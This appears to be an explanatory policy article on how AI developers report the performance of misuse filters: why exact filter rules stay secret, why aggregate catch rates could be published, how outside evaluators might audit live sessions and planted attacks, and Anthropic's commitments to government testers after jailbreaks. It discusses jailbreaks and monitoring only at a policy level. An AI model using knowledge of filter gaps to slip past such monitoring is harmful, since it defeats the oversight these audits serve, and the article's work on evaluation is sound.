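Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, also notes that the September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. He says the report is more useful to security teams than OpenAI's similar reports because it analyses several campaigns in depth and lists technical traces that defenders can search for.

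Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. An attacker could use the filter's exact rules, or a list of the attacks it misses, as a guide. The UK institute also accepts that details of safeguards can be commercially sensitive, and suggests publishing redacted versions of the assessment. Anthropic did this with its August risk report, which the system card for Fable 5.1 links to.

These reasons apply less well to totals, since a catch rate of 77%, for example, wouldn't help anyone write a better jailbreak. Some figures may be missing because nobody has measured them. Anthropic can't publish a live catch rate without first reviewing the sessions that its filter let through. Companies may also have a commercial reason to withhold figures, because the first to publish an unflattering one could look less safe than competitors that publish nothing.

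Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the figures without making the details public. They could draw the samples themselves, see how the company defines a session, and test whether its reviewers recognise disguised attacks. They could also compare the ban records with the published cases and make sure nobody had warned the staff about a planted attack. To be credible, they would need the right to publish an agreed set of totals even if the results were bad, and pay that didn't depend on what they found.

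In June, Anthropic promised the US government that official evaluators would get early access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It also promised to share new safeguards after significant jailbreaks so that the government can test them. The commitments don't include giving evaluators random samples of live sessions, which they would need to estimate how much misuse the filter misses.
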